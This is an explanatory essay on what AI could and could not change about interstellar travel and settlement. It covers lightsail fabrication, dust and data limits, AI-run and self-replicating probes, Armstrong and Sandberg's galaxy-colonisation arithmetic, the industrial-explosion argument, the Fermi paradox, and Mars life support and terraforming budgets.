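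Researchers made a lightsail sheet 60 millimetres square and 200 nanometres thick, with about 1.5 billion holes. Its features are large enough for ordinary chip-making equipment, which projects the whole pattern through a mask instead of drawing it with an electron beam. The researchers calculated that this would cut the time to pattern a ten-square-metre sail from 15 years to one day, and the cost from €26 million to €3,000. The one-day figure in Brown University's *Researchers develop new design and fabrication method to make lightsails* (2025) appears to come from this calculation. Nobody has made a sail that large, with nearly 2,800 times the area of the sheet.

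In a 2024 preprint, Norder, Yin and colleagues report shining a laser on the sheet at wavelengths from 1,530 to 1,620 nanometres. The reflected light agreed well with a simulation of the sheet as made, which etching had left thinner and with larger holes than planned. A sail would receive light in that range only until it reached about 4% of light speed, so the test covered roughly the first fifth of the necessary wavelengths. They did not test the sheet under anything like a launch laser. Ten square metres of the pentagonal design would weigh about three grams, compared with the original target of one gram.

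This is good evidence that AI can improve parts of a starship, much as it improved NASA's antennas. People still chose the material, the goal and the constraint that led to the new pattern.

Caltech researchers have measured the push of laser light on a membrane 40 micrometres wide attached to tiny springs, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Interstellar travel faces steep hurdles*. *Скорость света на 20%* (2026) reports that a group from three American universities has made a three-layer sail material that reflects more than half of the laser light and absorbs less than 4%. Absorbing 4% would still be far too much, because a ten-square-metre sail hit by 100 gigawatts of laser light would have to reach more than 7,000 °C to radiate the heat away, and no solid could survive that. To stay below about 700 °C, the sail can absorb only around one part in 100,000 of the light.

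### Dust, data and decades alone

At 0.1c, a one-milligram grain of sand hits a spacecraft with the energy of about 100 kilograms of TNT. Grains that large are very rare between the stars, but smaller ones and gas will slowly wear away the front of the craft. The Daedalus designers added a beryllium shield of up to 50 tonnes. A light sail could turn edge-on after launch, and Benford cites studies suggesting that dust would pass straight through a thin sail and do almost no damage. Nobody has tested this at such speeds, because laboratory dust accelerators reach only about 100 km/s, 1/600 of Starshot's planned speed.

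Sending data home is harder. Benford says the probe's laser beam would be wider than the Earth's orbit by the time it arrived. If a probe sent one watt of light in a beam exactly that wide, a receiver covering a square kilometre would catch about 70 photons per second. A probe weighing a few grams might transmit only a thousandth of a watt, so the receiver would catch about one photon every 14 seconds. Benford therefore expects that 100 kilobytes of data, about one small photograph, could take decades to arrive.

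Milner had hoped for video, but Mason Peck, a former NASA chief technologist, told Scientific American that even a single yes-or-no answer would be valuable, such as whether a planet's air contains a certain amount of oxygen. Software could help a lot by choosing which picture to send or working out the answer on board. The hardware is also improving. Small sails released from the space station in December 2025 were the first spacecraft of their size to send complete packets of data to the ground, according to Universe Today's *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions*, though Alpha Centauri is about 100 billion times further away than they were.

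A sensible design would give up some speed to return more data. Benford says that in the cheapest designs, speed is proportional to 1/m^(1/4), where m is the probe's mass. A probe travelling at 0.1c could therefore be 16 times as heavy as one at 0.2c for about the same cost and carry a much better transmitter, but it would arrive 22 years later.

Nobody could repair the probe during its flight. When a memory chip on Voyager 1 failed in 2023, the probe sent back gibberish for five months while engineers worked out how to move its software to other chips. Sending a command and receiving the reply took about 45 hours. From Alpha Centauri, a single exchange would take almost nine years, so the probe has to diagnose its own faults. To have a 90% chance of surviving a 44-year flight, a ship can have only about a 0.24% chance of failing in any one year. Launching many cheap probes is another way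 to deal with failure, but it doesn't help a large ship with people on board.

### Which problems would yield to better thinking?

AI could help most where a simulator or a small experiment can quickly show whether a design is good. That includes the sail's material and shape. The shape has to keep the sail in the beam, because a sail can drift off course within milliseconds and a correction from Earth would take seconds to arrive. Benford reports that small cone-shaped sails have stayed centred on a microwave beam in the laboratory, and that flat sails could do the same with the right surface pattern. These patterns add mass, so designers have to trade stability against low mass, and optimisation programs are good at such problems. AI could also help keep the lasers in step, control fusion fuel and write the software that repairs a ship in flight.

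Other obstacles mostly concern industry and energy. Even with a perfect blueprint for the laser array, somebody has to manufacture 100 million lasers and store enough electricity to run them. Robots that build more robots might make this much cheaper, but that depends on progress in automating physical work, which has been slower than progress in software. The array would also be a powerful weapon, so other countries would have to trust whoever controlled it, and a better laser design would not create that trust.

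Larger ships need a larger economy. Benford mentions an argument by Kevin Parkin, who developed Starshot's system model, that energy production has doubled every 40 years since 1800 and that the simplest crewed missions could be affordable by the end of the century. At that rate, the world would produce less than four times as much energy in 2100 as it does now. Pushing the 1,000-tonne ship to 0.1c with light would still take more than two years of energy production at the 2100 rate, so Parkin's estimate looks optimistic unless the ship is much smaller.

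Physics fixes the other requirements. No design can reduce the energy of a given mass at a given speed, make light push harder, or get a signal home from Alpha Centauri in less than 4.4 years. Laser beams also spread with distance, so focusing light with a wavelength of one micrometre on a five-metre sail ten million kilometres away requires an array about two kilometres wide, however engineers arrange it.

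The flight time also limits how much AI can speed up the project. Suppose Starshot needs 35 years of development, 22 years of flight and four years for the first signal to come back, or 61 years in total. If AI cut the development time to zero, the first signal would still take 26 years, so the project would finish at most 2.3 times as fast. Engineers could not learn much by trial and error, because each full test would take a generation.

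Faster progress could even delay the launch. A ship that leaves in 2060 at 0.05c would arrive in 2148, but one that leaves in 2090 at 0.1c would arrive in 2134 and overtake it. If people expect AI to keep improving ships quickly, it makes sense to wait.

### Sending machines instead of people

The easiest way to reduce a starship's mass is to send machines instead of people. Machines don't need air, food or company, and they can spend decades switched off. A small probe can also survive accelerations that would kill a person. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) estimates that transporting one human would take about 100 tonnes of spacecraft. A crew of 100 would therefore need a 10,000-tonne ship, whose kinetic energy at 0.1c would equal about seven and a half years of world energy use.

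Hein and Baxter describe four kinds of AI-run probe. An Explorer carries out a mission planned in advance, deals with faults and perhaps makes its own spare parts. A Philosopher does original science, forming and testing hypotheses about what it finds. A Founder builds a habitat for people who might come later, and an Ambassador handles contact with aliens. They think most of these tasks need only narrow AI that is very good at specific jobs, although a Founder would need broader abilities.

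Current systems seem much closer to an Explorer than to a Philosopher. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on promising ideas within hours, and a probe that did this at Alpha Centauri would have nobody nearby to tell it to try again. Hein and Baxter also warn that an AI trained only on conditions in our solar system could fail badly somewhere very different. Engineers could radio better software to the probe during the flight, so its AI could be decades newer than its hardware when it arrived.

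An earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (Hein, 2016), identified power and waste heat as the main constraints on AI probes. For a probe with the computing power of a human brain in the 2050s, Hein and Baxter estimate 40 tonnes of computers, 100 tonnes of solar panels, 100 tonnes of radiators and 20 tonnes of everything else. The radiators are so heavy because a ship in space can get rid of heat only by radiating it. At about 77 °C, a radiator gives off around 850 watts per square metre from each side, so getting rid of 100 megawatts would need a panel as large as eight football pitches.

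The 260-tonne total is very uncertain. It assumes that matching a brain takes 10²⁰ operations per second. In a 2020 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough. If he is right, and everything else scales down in proportion, the equipment would have a mass of less than three kilograms. Better algorithms could reduce that mass further, so this is one of the few parts of a starship that AI research is already improving for other reasons.

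Hein and Baxter's plan also has a gap. They would switch the main computer off between the stars, because solar panels don't work there, but they also expect the AI to maintain the ship on the way. A small nuclear power source and a simpler computer could probably do that job, though they would add some mass.

Machines alone are enough for exploration, but not for human settlement unless the settlers are themselves software. In one proposal, a Founder would carry frozen embryos, or build human cells from genetic data sent by radio, and then raise the first children. Hein and Baxter note that the children would need the right microbes as well as food and air, and that nobody knows whether machines could replace human parents. They cite the anthropologist Ian Tattersall's prediction that a group of infants with no adults would develop pathologically and die out. It is hard to see how anyone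 could test the proposal ethically before launch.

A probe could also make the journey easier for later ships. The paper's example is a short story by Baxter in which a probe slows down at Alpha Centauri with its own fusion engine, then builds a beam station from local materials. Later ships can use the beam to brake, so they don't have to carry fuel for stopping and can bring far more cargo.

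## Could self-replicating probes settle the galaxy and beyond?

A probe that could build a beam station from local rock might also be able to build another probe. If every copy flew on to a new star and did the same, the descendants of a single probe could eventually reach the whole galaxy. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to make these von Neumann probes possible. They are named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could copy itself.

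### The machine and its instructions

Self-copying seems to lead to an endless regress. A machine needs a plan of itself to build a copy, and the copy needs the plan too, so the plan apparently has to contain a plan of the plan, and so on. Von Neumann avoided this by using the plan twice. In the version that Hein and Baxter give, a constructor A builds whatever its instructions describe, and a copier B duplicates the instructions without interpreting them. If I is the set of instructions for building A and B, then

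A + I → a new A and B

B + I → a new I

Together, the two steps produce a second complete machine with its own instructions. Living cells work in much the same way, reading their DNA to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Biologists discovered this only after von Neumann had described the principle.

His scheme shows that self-copying is logically possible, but it assumes a supply of ready-made parts, and a spacecraft would have to start with rock. In 1980 Robert Freitas published a design for a fusion-powered probe that would copy itself from raw materials. According to Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), the part that copies itself would have a mass of 500 tonnes and take 500 years to make each copy, mostly because it collects fuel slowly. They praise Freitas for detailing every stage of replication, but Borgue and Hein, in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*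 (2020), criticise him for not giving a concrete system architecture to show that the probe was feasible.

Self-replicating probes could fill the galaxy even if each copy took 500 years to make. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, and a population that starts with one probe would pass that number after 38 doublings, or 19,000 years of copying. Spreading across the galaxy would take longer. If each hop covers ten light years at a tenth of light speed, it takes 100 years of flight plus 500 years of copying. The frontier then moves at one-sixtieth of light speed and reaches the far side of the galaxy, about 75,000 light years from the Sun, in 4.5 million years. Instant copying would cut this to 750,000 years. Both times are short compared with the galaxy's age of more than ten billion years.

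### Eternity in six hours

Armstrong and Sandberg ask whether a civilisation could start settling every galaxy within its reach. They use exploratory engineering and assume that people can automate any task they can perform and will eventually be able to do anything that nature does. AI and self-replicating machines are therefore assumptions of the paper rather than findings. Armstrong and Sandberg expect both to become available over the next few millennia.

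"Eternity in Six Hours" starts with the replicator, the part of the probe that makes copies after arrival. It takes Freitas's 500 tonnes as the upper limit. Its model for a smaller version is a one-gram acorn, which can grow into an oak tree that makes more acorns. DNA can store about 10²¹ bits per gram, so the blueprints and the AI's data would need no more than a few grams. The paper settles on 30 grams for the replicator, including manipulator arms. That figure is a judgement rather than the result of a design, and the comparison with an acorn is limited because an acorn grows in soil and air and never has to make a computer or a rocket.

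Launching the replicators takes an enormous amount of energy, which would come from a Dyson swarm, many separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg propose taking Mercury apart for the material. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface, use the power to mine rock and throw it into space, and turn half of it into collectors. The new collectors beam power back to the mines, which speeds up the mining.

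At Mercury's distance, sunlight delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre. With the paper's assumed efficiency of one-third, the first panels supply three gigawatts. A tenth of that power is used to lift material off Mercury. At nine megajoules per kilogram, it lifts 33 kilograms a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. Half of this material is usable, enough for roughly 670 square kilometres of collectors at about four kilograms per square metre. Processing each batch and moving it into orbit takes another five years. At this rate of growth, Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the material removed in the last four years.

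The exact figures matter little, since even if every step took ten times as long, the job would take 312 years. But the calculation treats energy as the only limit, so the mines, launchers and factories have to multiply as fast as the power supply. It assumes that full automation would make this possible, which is the hardest part to justify.

The probes carry no engine for the launch. Fixed installations such as coilguns, which accelerate a projectile with a series of magnetic coils, fire them straight at their target galaxies. A coilgun that accelerated probes at 1,000 times Earth's gravity would need to be about 41 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun to bring them to 80% of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg don't design a coilgun, but they mention lasers and particle beams as alternatives that need no barrel.

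Each probe uses a rocket only to brake. A fusion rocket slowing from 80% of light speed needs a mass ratio of about 450,000, so the 30-gram replicator needs a 13.6-tonne probe, rounded up to 15 tonnes. On arrival, the replicator copies itself, builds a new swarm and sends probes to the stars of its galaxy. Two or three generations are enough to reach nearly every star.

The six hours in the title come from the fusion case. The kinetic energy of one probe is

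(γ − 1)mc² = 0.667 × 15,000 kg × c² ≈ 9.0 × 10²⁰ J

or about a year and a half of world energy use. At that speed, probes can reach 7.6 × 10⁸ galaxies, and each galaxy gets two in case dust destroys one:

2 × 7.6 × 10⁸ × 9.0 × 10²⁰ J ≈ 1.37 × 10³⁰ J

The launchers waste half their energy, so they need 2.74 × 10³⁰ joules. The swarm turns a third of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts into useful power, or about 1.27 × 10²⁶ watts. At that rate, it takes about 21,600 seconds, or six hours, to power the launches. The probes would fly for millions or billions of years.

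### Small changes, large consequences

The mass of the replicator has a huge effect on the result, because everything else scales with it.

| Braking rocket | Launch speed | Number of probes | Time with a 30-gram replicator | Time with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 230 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 1.5 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
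| None | 0.99c | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

With Freitas's replicator, each fusion probe would have a mass of 250 million tonnes at launch, and the project would take 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg reasonably reply that this is still very short on a cosmic scale. But a civilisation would have to sustain the project for longer than any government has lasted, which is much harder than sparing six hours of power on a whim.

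The real mass could easily lie between those two. In the 30-gram design, the probe uses up everything except the replicator, including its engine, as it brakes. If a one-tonne fusion engine had to survive to the end of braking, the six hours would become about 23 years. Fission has a stricter minimum mass, because a chain reaction in uranium-235 needs at least several hundred grams even in ideal conditions. Every kilogram left at the end of braking adds about 1,000 tonnes to the launch mass.

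Armstrong and Sandberg say that fission efficiency may be where their claim to be conservative is weakest. They assume that the rocket uses 90% of the energy available from its uranium, perhaps by reprocessing spent fuel on the way. At 50%, which they think existing reactor designs could exceed, the launch mass rises from 31 tonnes to about 3,500 tonnes. They also count intergalactic dust among their most vulnerable assumptions. The number of probes needed for one to get through is

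R = exp(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of grains large enough to destroy it. At 99% of light speed R is about 31, so they send 40 probes to each galaxy. Ten times as much dust would raise R to about 7 × 10¹⁴.

Armstrong and Sandberg also set A, the probe's cross-section, at one square centimetre, reasoning that a probe could pack itself up for the journey. A 15-tonne probe as dense as water would have to be 150 kilometres long to be that thin. With a cross-section of one square metre, the formula gives more than 10^1,000 probes per galaxy. A thicker probe would therefore need very good shielding, which they mention but leave out of the calculation. A much better engineer might solve this problem, but intelligence can't change the amount of dust.

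### Doubling every year

Mercury disappears so quickly because the machinery grows at a rate proportional to its size. Anything that grows this way has a fixed doubling time, T, and after t years it is 2^(t/T) times as large. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles about every 23 years and is a third larger after a decade. If it doubled every year, it would be 1,024 times as large after a decade.

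Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argued in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI could make industry grow like this on Earth. In the first of their three stages, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers, and the stock of robots and factories doubles about once a year. Eventually, nanotechnology could cut the doubling time to weeks or days.

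In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated the second stage from American input–output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do human work at a competitive cost.) Von Neumann also supplied the mathematics for this, showing how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

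Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Today's economy grows more slowly mainly because workers can't be manufactured. Extra factories would have no one to run them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If robots did the work, most output could go into more robots and factories. Reinvesting only half of output would still double it every 20 months. Growth would start more slowly, because the economy has few robots and too few machine tools to make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

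If growth like this continued for about 13 doublings, industry would use as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight. Matching the output of Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would take about 43 doublings from current energy use. At one doubling a year, that is about 43 years, not much longer than they allow for dismantling Mercury.

Economists question the premise that everything can be automated. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that "weak links", tasks that improve slowly and hold back the rest, limit the growth explosion. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That works only if the freed workers can learn the remaining task.

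Robots are another weak point. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra says that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but they are not very useful. She suspects that their brains limit them more than their bodies do, in which case better AI would help a lot. *Toward deep automation* dismisses humanoid robots building humanoid robots as "neither credible nor realistic", and notes that one robot hand costs €110,000. Binder also expects specialised machines to do most of the work. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, the technical version of his argument, the economy can still double in just over two years even if robots and computing cost ten times as much.

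The estimate describes what could happen if AI could do all human work, but not when or whether it will. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, made this objection. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes narrowing this gap by assuming AI systems of a stated ability and estimating how long they would need to develop a particular technology, but almost nobody has tried this.

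### Copying a whole economy in 500 tonnes

Binder's economy copies itself as a whole, with mines, chip factories, power stations and 402 industries trading with each other. Apart from living things, nothing smaller is known to make all its own parts. In 2020 researchers at the Weizmann Institute in Israel estimated the mass of everything people have built at about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Much of that is roads and houses, which a probe could do without, but Freitas's replicator would have to do the essential work with less than a billionth of the total mass.

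No existing machine comes close to being a self-replicating probe. According to Borgue and Hein, the only self-replicating hardware so far assembles copies from prefabricated parts. They therefore designed a probe that would copy only part of itself, using technology available now or soon. It would have a mass of less than 100 kilograms, not counting spare components, and work among the asteroids. A robotic arm would collect material, a printer would shape a clay of metal powder and binder into parts, and the arm would then assemble them.

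The probe could copy about 70% of its mass but could not leave the solar system. Its computers, sensors, solar cells, lasers and wiring would come from Earth, because the machines that print electronics are heavy, complicated and hard to copy. It would depend on sunlight, since asteroids contain too little uranium for a practical reactor. People on Earth would still manage some of its functions.

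Copying 70% of the probe's mass saves little launch mass, because the 47 kilograms that the probe can copy are mostly its mining and printing equipment. The other 23 kilograms of each copy come from Earth. An ordinary probe without the copying equipment would have a mass of 25 kilograms, so each copy saves only about two kilograms. Borgue and Hein think the approach would be worthwhile for missions that need more than roughly a dozen probes. On these masses alone, it would take about 24 probes to save any launch mass overall.

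The missing 30% is also the most important part for an interstellar probe, because a ship that carries 1,000 sets of chips can have at most 1,000 descendants, however good its printer is. The most advanced chip-printing machines weigh around 180 tonnes and have more than 100,000 parts, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them. Some engineers have suggested using vacuum tubes instead, which are much easier to make from raw materials. But a leading AI chip has about 200 billion transistors, and replacing them with one-gram tubes would take 200,000 tonnes of tubes. So a probe that needs clever AI to run its factory must also be able to make excellent chips there.

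Chips might slow growth on Earth as well. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* argued that doubling the production of advanced chips every year would be hard because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs and that older kinds are easier to make in quantity, though he said he had not investigated this in detail. His reply is more convincing for an economy than for a probe, because an economy can spend more on a difficult part, while a probe has to carry or make every machine in the supply chain.

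A superintelligence could make the most difference here, because it might find a much shorter way to make computers from rock, perhaps one based on biology. Bacteria are far smaller than a grain of sand and can copy themselves completely, but this doesn't show that a machine that small could also build a rocket.

### Errors and long flights

Self-replicating probes can accumulate copying mistakes over generations. The biologist Axel Kowald suggested in 2015 that these mistakes would eventually destroy any line of probes, which would explain why we don't see them. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, replies that error-correcting codes can keep the instructions intact.

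Ellery is probably right about the instructions. Suppose a blueprint has a trillion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of being copied wrongly. A single copy would have about 1,000 errors. If the probe keeps three independent copies and takes a majority vote on each bit, the chance of an error falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ per bit, or about three in a million for the entire blueprint.

Hardware is harder to protect, because a worn tool makes a slightly worse tool. Ellery proposes precise measurement and calibration. A laser tuned to a particular atom has the same wavelength in every star system, so a probe could check its parts against a standard that never wears out. The probe would still have to detect faults that its tests were not designed to find.

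Ellery also suggests limiting the number of generations, much as many human cells stop dividing after about 50 divisions. Since 38 doublings are enough to settle the galaxy, a limit of 40 would still allow it. The limit would prevent the runaway replication that Carl Sagan and William Newman warned about in 1983, in which the probes consume the galaxy within about 150 generations. But a probe whose generation counter broke would leave more descendants than the others, so this safeguard depends on the error correction.

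Probes would also have to survive long flights. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a probe able to lie dormant between stars could probably do so between galaxies. But Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away, and a probe travelling at 80% of light speed would age nearly two million years on the way. To have a 90% chance of surviving, it could have at most about a one-in-18-million chance of failing each year. Sending more probes helps if they fail independently. If 100 probes each have a 5% chance of arriving, there is a 99% chance that at least one will, but a shared design flaw could destroy them all.

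Some of the fuel would not last either. Armstrong and Sandberg base their fusion figures on deuterium and tritium, and half of any tritium decays every 12.3 years. Helium-3, which is stable and releases about as much energy, could replace the tritium. Fission probes have no such easy substitute for the longest trips. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a probe that coasted for 3.5 billion years would arrive with only 3% of its fuel.

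### Where is everybody?

If self-replicating probes are feasible, someone else might already have built them. About three-quarters of the stars in the Milky Way that could have planets with complex life are older than the Sun, yet we see no sign of anyone's probes. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that other galaxies make it much worse, because probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies.

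Nobody has found a Dyson swarm, which would absorb a star's light and give off heat as infrared radiation. Ellery reports that searches with two infrared space telescopes found none, and nobody has seen a galaxy that looks as if swarms surround all its stars.

How much this counts against feasibility depends on what we would expect to see. If p is the probability that the technology is feasible before we look at the sky, and s is the chance that we would have seen signs of it if it is, then seeing nothing changes the probability to

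p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose we initially give self-replicating probes a 50% chance of being feasible. Seeing no sign of them lowers that to about 9% if we would have had a 90% chance of seeing signs were they feasible, but only to 47% if we would have had a 10% chance. An empty sky is therefore strong evidence against feasible probes only if other civilisations are likely to exist, send probes and leave visible signs.

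We may see no alien probes because there are no other civilizations to send them. Sandberg, Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that scientists are so uncertain about how often life and intelligence arise that we could quite easily be alone in the observable universe. Considering millions of other galaxies weakens this explanation, as Armstrong and Sandberg say, but does not rule it out, because the chance of intelligent life on a given planet could be almost arbitrarily small.

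Other civilisations may exist but remain in their home systems. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum have suggested that fast-growing civilisations exhaust their resources and collapse, while the survivors expand slowly. Ellery objects that a probe needs far less material than a star system contains, so the limits on a growing population don't apply. Armstrong and Sandberg add that a single dissenting group could launch the probes, out of idealism or to escape everyone else. An explanation based on motives therefore has to apply to every faction of every civilisation.

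Some astronomers have proposed another possibility, that AI destroys civilisations before they settle other planets. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that the disaster would have to strike every time, and that a civilisation might launch its first probes only a few decades after inventing the dangerous technology. An AI that outlived its makers might also send its own probes.

Alien probes could also be here without our knowing. Astronomers would have almost no chance of spotting a dormant 30-gram replicator in the asteroid belt. Ellery proposes looking on the Moon, where a probe might have built nuclear reactors that left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium in the rock. He runs a research centre on self-replication and expects the technology soon, so he is not a neutral judge of its feasibility, but people could carry out this test.

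There is also a selection effect. If expanding civilisations take over every planet they reach, people can evolve only in places that nobody has reached yet. Our neighbourhood would then look empty even if such expansion were common in the universe, though we might still see signs of it in distant galaxies.

The remaining explanation is that the technology is limited. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that there might be limits on what can be automated, how fast a large object can go or how long a machine can last. They think this is less likely because a limit would have to stop every species. But a physical limit would, since dust and radioactive decay are the same for everyone. Such a limit might block travel between galaxies but leave nearby stars within reach, and nobody on Earth would have noticed a civilisation that had settled only a few of those.

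## What would AI change about settling Mars?

Mars is the best place to see what settlers would face, because spacecraft have measured conditions there for decades. It has a day slightly longer than ours, plenty of water ice and nearly as much surface area as all of Earth's continents. But it is colder than most of Antarctica, and nobody could breathe its air. Kite, Essunfeld and colleagues (2026) describe three possible futures in *A research roadmap for assessing the feasibility of warming Mars*. People could keep temporary bases like those in Antarctica, live permanently in covered habitats, or change the climate of whole regions.

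### What settlers would face

Earth overtakes Mars on its faster orbit about every 26 months, and ships can make the trip with a reasonable amount of fuel only around that time. The interval in days, S, depends on the lengths of the two planets' years:

1/S = 1/365 − 1/687, so S ≈ 780

The flight from Earth to Mars takes six to nine months, and a crew would then wait about 500 days for a good opportunity to return. Radio signals take 3 to 22 minutes each way.

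The air pressure on Mars is about 6 millibars, compared with 1,013 at sea level on Earth, and the air is nearly all carbon dioxide. Water boils well below body temperature at that pressure, so anyone outside needs a pressure suit. The average temperature is about −63 °C.

Mars also lacks the thick air and global magnetic field that protect people on Earth from cosmic rays. *Radiation environment in exploration-class space missions and plants' responses* gives measured doses of 1.84 millisieverts (mSv) a day on the way to Mars and 0.64 on the surface. On a mission with 180 days of travel each way and 500 days on Mars, a crew member would receive

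(360 × 1.84) + (500 × 0.64) ≈ 980 mSv

This radiation dose is roughly 400 times what an average person gets from natural sources in a year, and well above NASA's career limit of 600 mSv. Two-thirds of it comes from the journey, so faster ships would help a lot. Timing also matters, because an active Sun deflects more cosmic rays. *Crewed Missions to Mars* (2022) reports that the Curiosity rover measured roughly 60% more radiation in 2020, when the Sun was quiet, than in 2013. A settler living unprotected on the surface would receive about 230 mSv a year. A few metres of soil over the roof would block most of that, so protecting settlers there would mainly require digging.

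Low gravity is much harder to assess. Mars has 38% of Earth's gravity, and nobody knows how that affects the body over several years. Astronauts on the space station lose bone in weightlessness unless they exercise hard. Only the 12 people who walked on the Moon have lived in partial gravity, and none stayed much longer than three days. No mammal is known to have gone from conception to birth in space. Doctors therefore can't say whether a woman could safely carry a pregnancy on Mars, or whether her child's bones, heart and sense of balance would develop normally.

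### Closing the loop

Each day, a person needs about 0.8 kilograms of oxygen, several litres of water and nearly two kilograms of packaged food. Settlers would have to recycle most of this from breath, urine, sweat and other waste.

NASA said in 2023 that equipment on the International Space Station had recovered 98% of the station's water. Four people who each used 3.8 litres a day on an 860-day Mars mission would need 13 tonnes of water without recycling, but only about 260 kilograms with 98% recovery, as long as the equipment kept working. If equipment fails on the station, astronauts can get spare parts within months and go home within hours.

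Oxygen is harder. The station makes it by splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen. Engineers have recovered some of that water by reacting the hydrogen with the carbon dioxide that the crew breathe out:

CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O

Half of the hydrogen ends up in methane (CH₄), which the station vents into space, so there is only enough hydrogen to recover about half of the oxygen. This loss matters less on Mars, where settlers could use the methane as rocket fuel and get more hydrogen from ice.

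The station gets almost all its food from Earth. Feeding one settler this way for 20 years would take about 13 tonnes of food. Kite and colleagues put the current advertised price of delivery to the Martian surface at about $100,000 per kilogram, so delivering that food would cost $1.3 billion. At the $2,000 per kilogram they assume for the future, it would still cost $26 million. A permanent settlement therefore has to farm, which means keeping people, plants and microbes in balance.

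Several groups have tested life-support recycling on Earth. In the early 1970s three people lived for six months in BIOS-3, a sealed Soviet facility in Siberia that recycled nearly all its air and water but only part of its food. Chinese volunteers took turns living in Lunar Palace 1 in Beijing for 370 days in 2017 and 2018, and the organisers reported recycling about 98% of the materials.

The most ambitious trial was Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona covering more than a hectare. Eight people went in for two years in September 1991. Over the first 16 months, oxygen fell from 20.9% of the air to about 14.5%, which is like living at an altitude of around 4,000 metres, and the organisers had to pump in more. Microbes in the rich farm soil were using oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide faster than the plants could reverse the process. Researchers were puzzled that carbon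 dioxide had not risen to match the fall in oxygen, until they found that bare concrete in the building had absorbed the carbon dioxide and formed calcium carbonate, which locked the oxygen away.

An AI with a good knowledge of soil and concrete might have predicted this before Biosphere 2 was sealed, but it would have had to think to include the walls in a model of the air. The habitat also lost most of its pollinating insects while ants and cockroaches thrived, and probably no model at the time could have predicted all of that.

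### Oxygen from Martian air

Settlers don't need a perfect loop if they can top it up with local materials. The only test of this on Mars so far is MOXIE, a microwave-sized instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover. It compressed the thin air, heated it to about 800 °C and used electricity to split an oxygen atom from each carbon dioxide molecule. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Oxygen-Generating Experiment MOXIE Completes Mars Mission* (2023), it made 122 grams of oxygen in 16 runs. Its best rate was 12 grams an hour, twice the original goal, at a purity of at least 98%. An adult uses about 35 grams an hour, so MOXIE's best rate was about a third of what one person needs.

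Most of the demand for oxygen would come from rockets. *Designing the bioproduction of Martian rocket propellant* estimates that lifting a crew off Mars takes about 30 tons of methane and liquid oxygen, which would cost around $8 billion to send from Earth. About 23 tons of that would be oxygen, which MOXIE would need nearly 220 years to make at its top rate.

*Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* says that a human mission would need a plant 100 to 200 times bigger. By the same arithmetic, a plant 100 times as productive would fill the tank in 26 months, just in time for the next launch window, and one 200 times as productive would fill it in 13.

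AI could help design this plant, and engineers could test it on Earth in a chamber of thin carbon dioxide. On Mars, however, the plant would have to run for a year or more in dust and cold, with nobody there to change a filter, and it would have to liquefy and store the oxygen, none of which MOXIE had to do.

### A budget for a thicker atmosphere

The traditional plan for terraforming Mars, or making it more like Earth, was to release carbon dioxide frozen or trapped on the planet. The gas would warm Mars, which would release more gas. In 2018 the planetary scientists Bruce Jakosky and Christopher Edwards added up the carbon dioxide that spacecraft had found in the polar ice, soil and minerals. They estimated that people could realistically release enough to raise the atmospheric pressure to about 20 millibars, which would warm the planet by less than 10 °C. Warming it to near the melting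 point of ice would take about 1,000 millibars.

These figures are open to some argument. *Feasibility of keeping Mars warm with nanoparticles* (Ansari, Kite and colleagues, 2024) suggests that if the planet were already warmed in some other way, its atmospheric pressure could rise by a factor of 2 to 20, partly over centuries. But even the top of that range is about 120 millibars. A superintelligence could find a carbon dioxide deposit that everyone has missed, but intelligence alone could not add to the amount Mars has.

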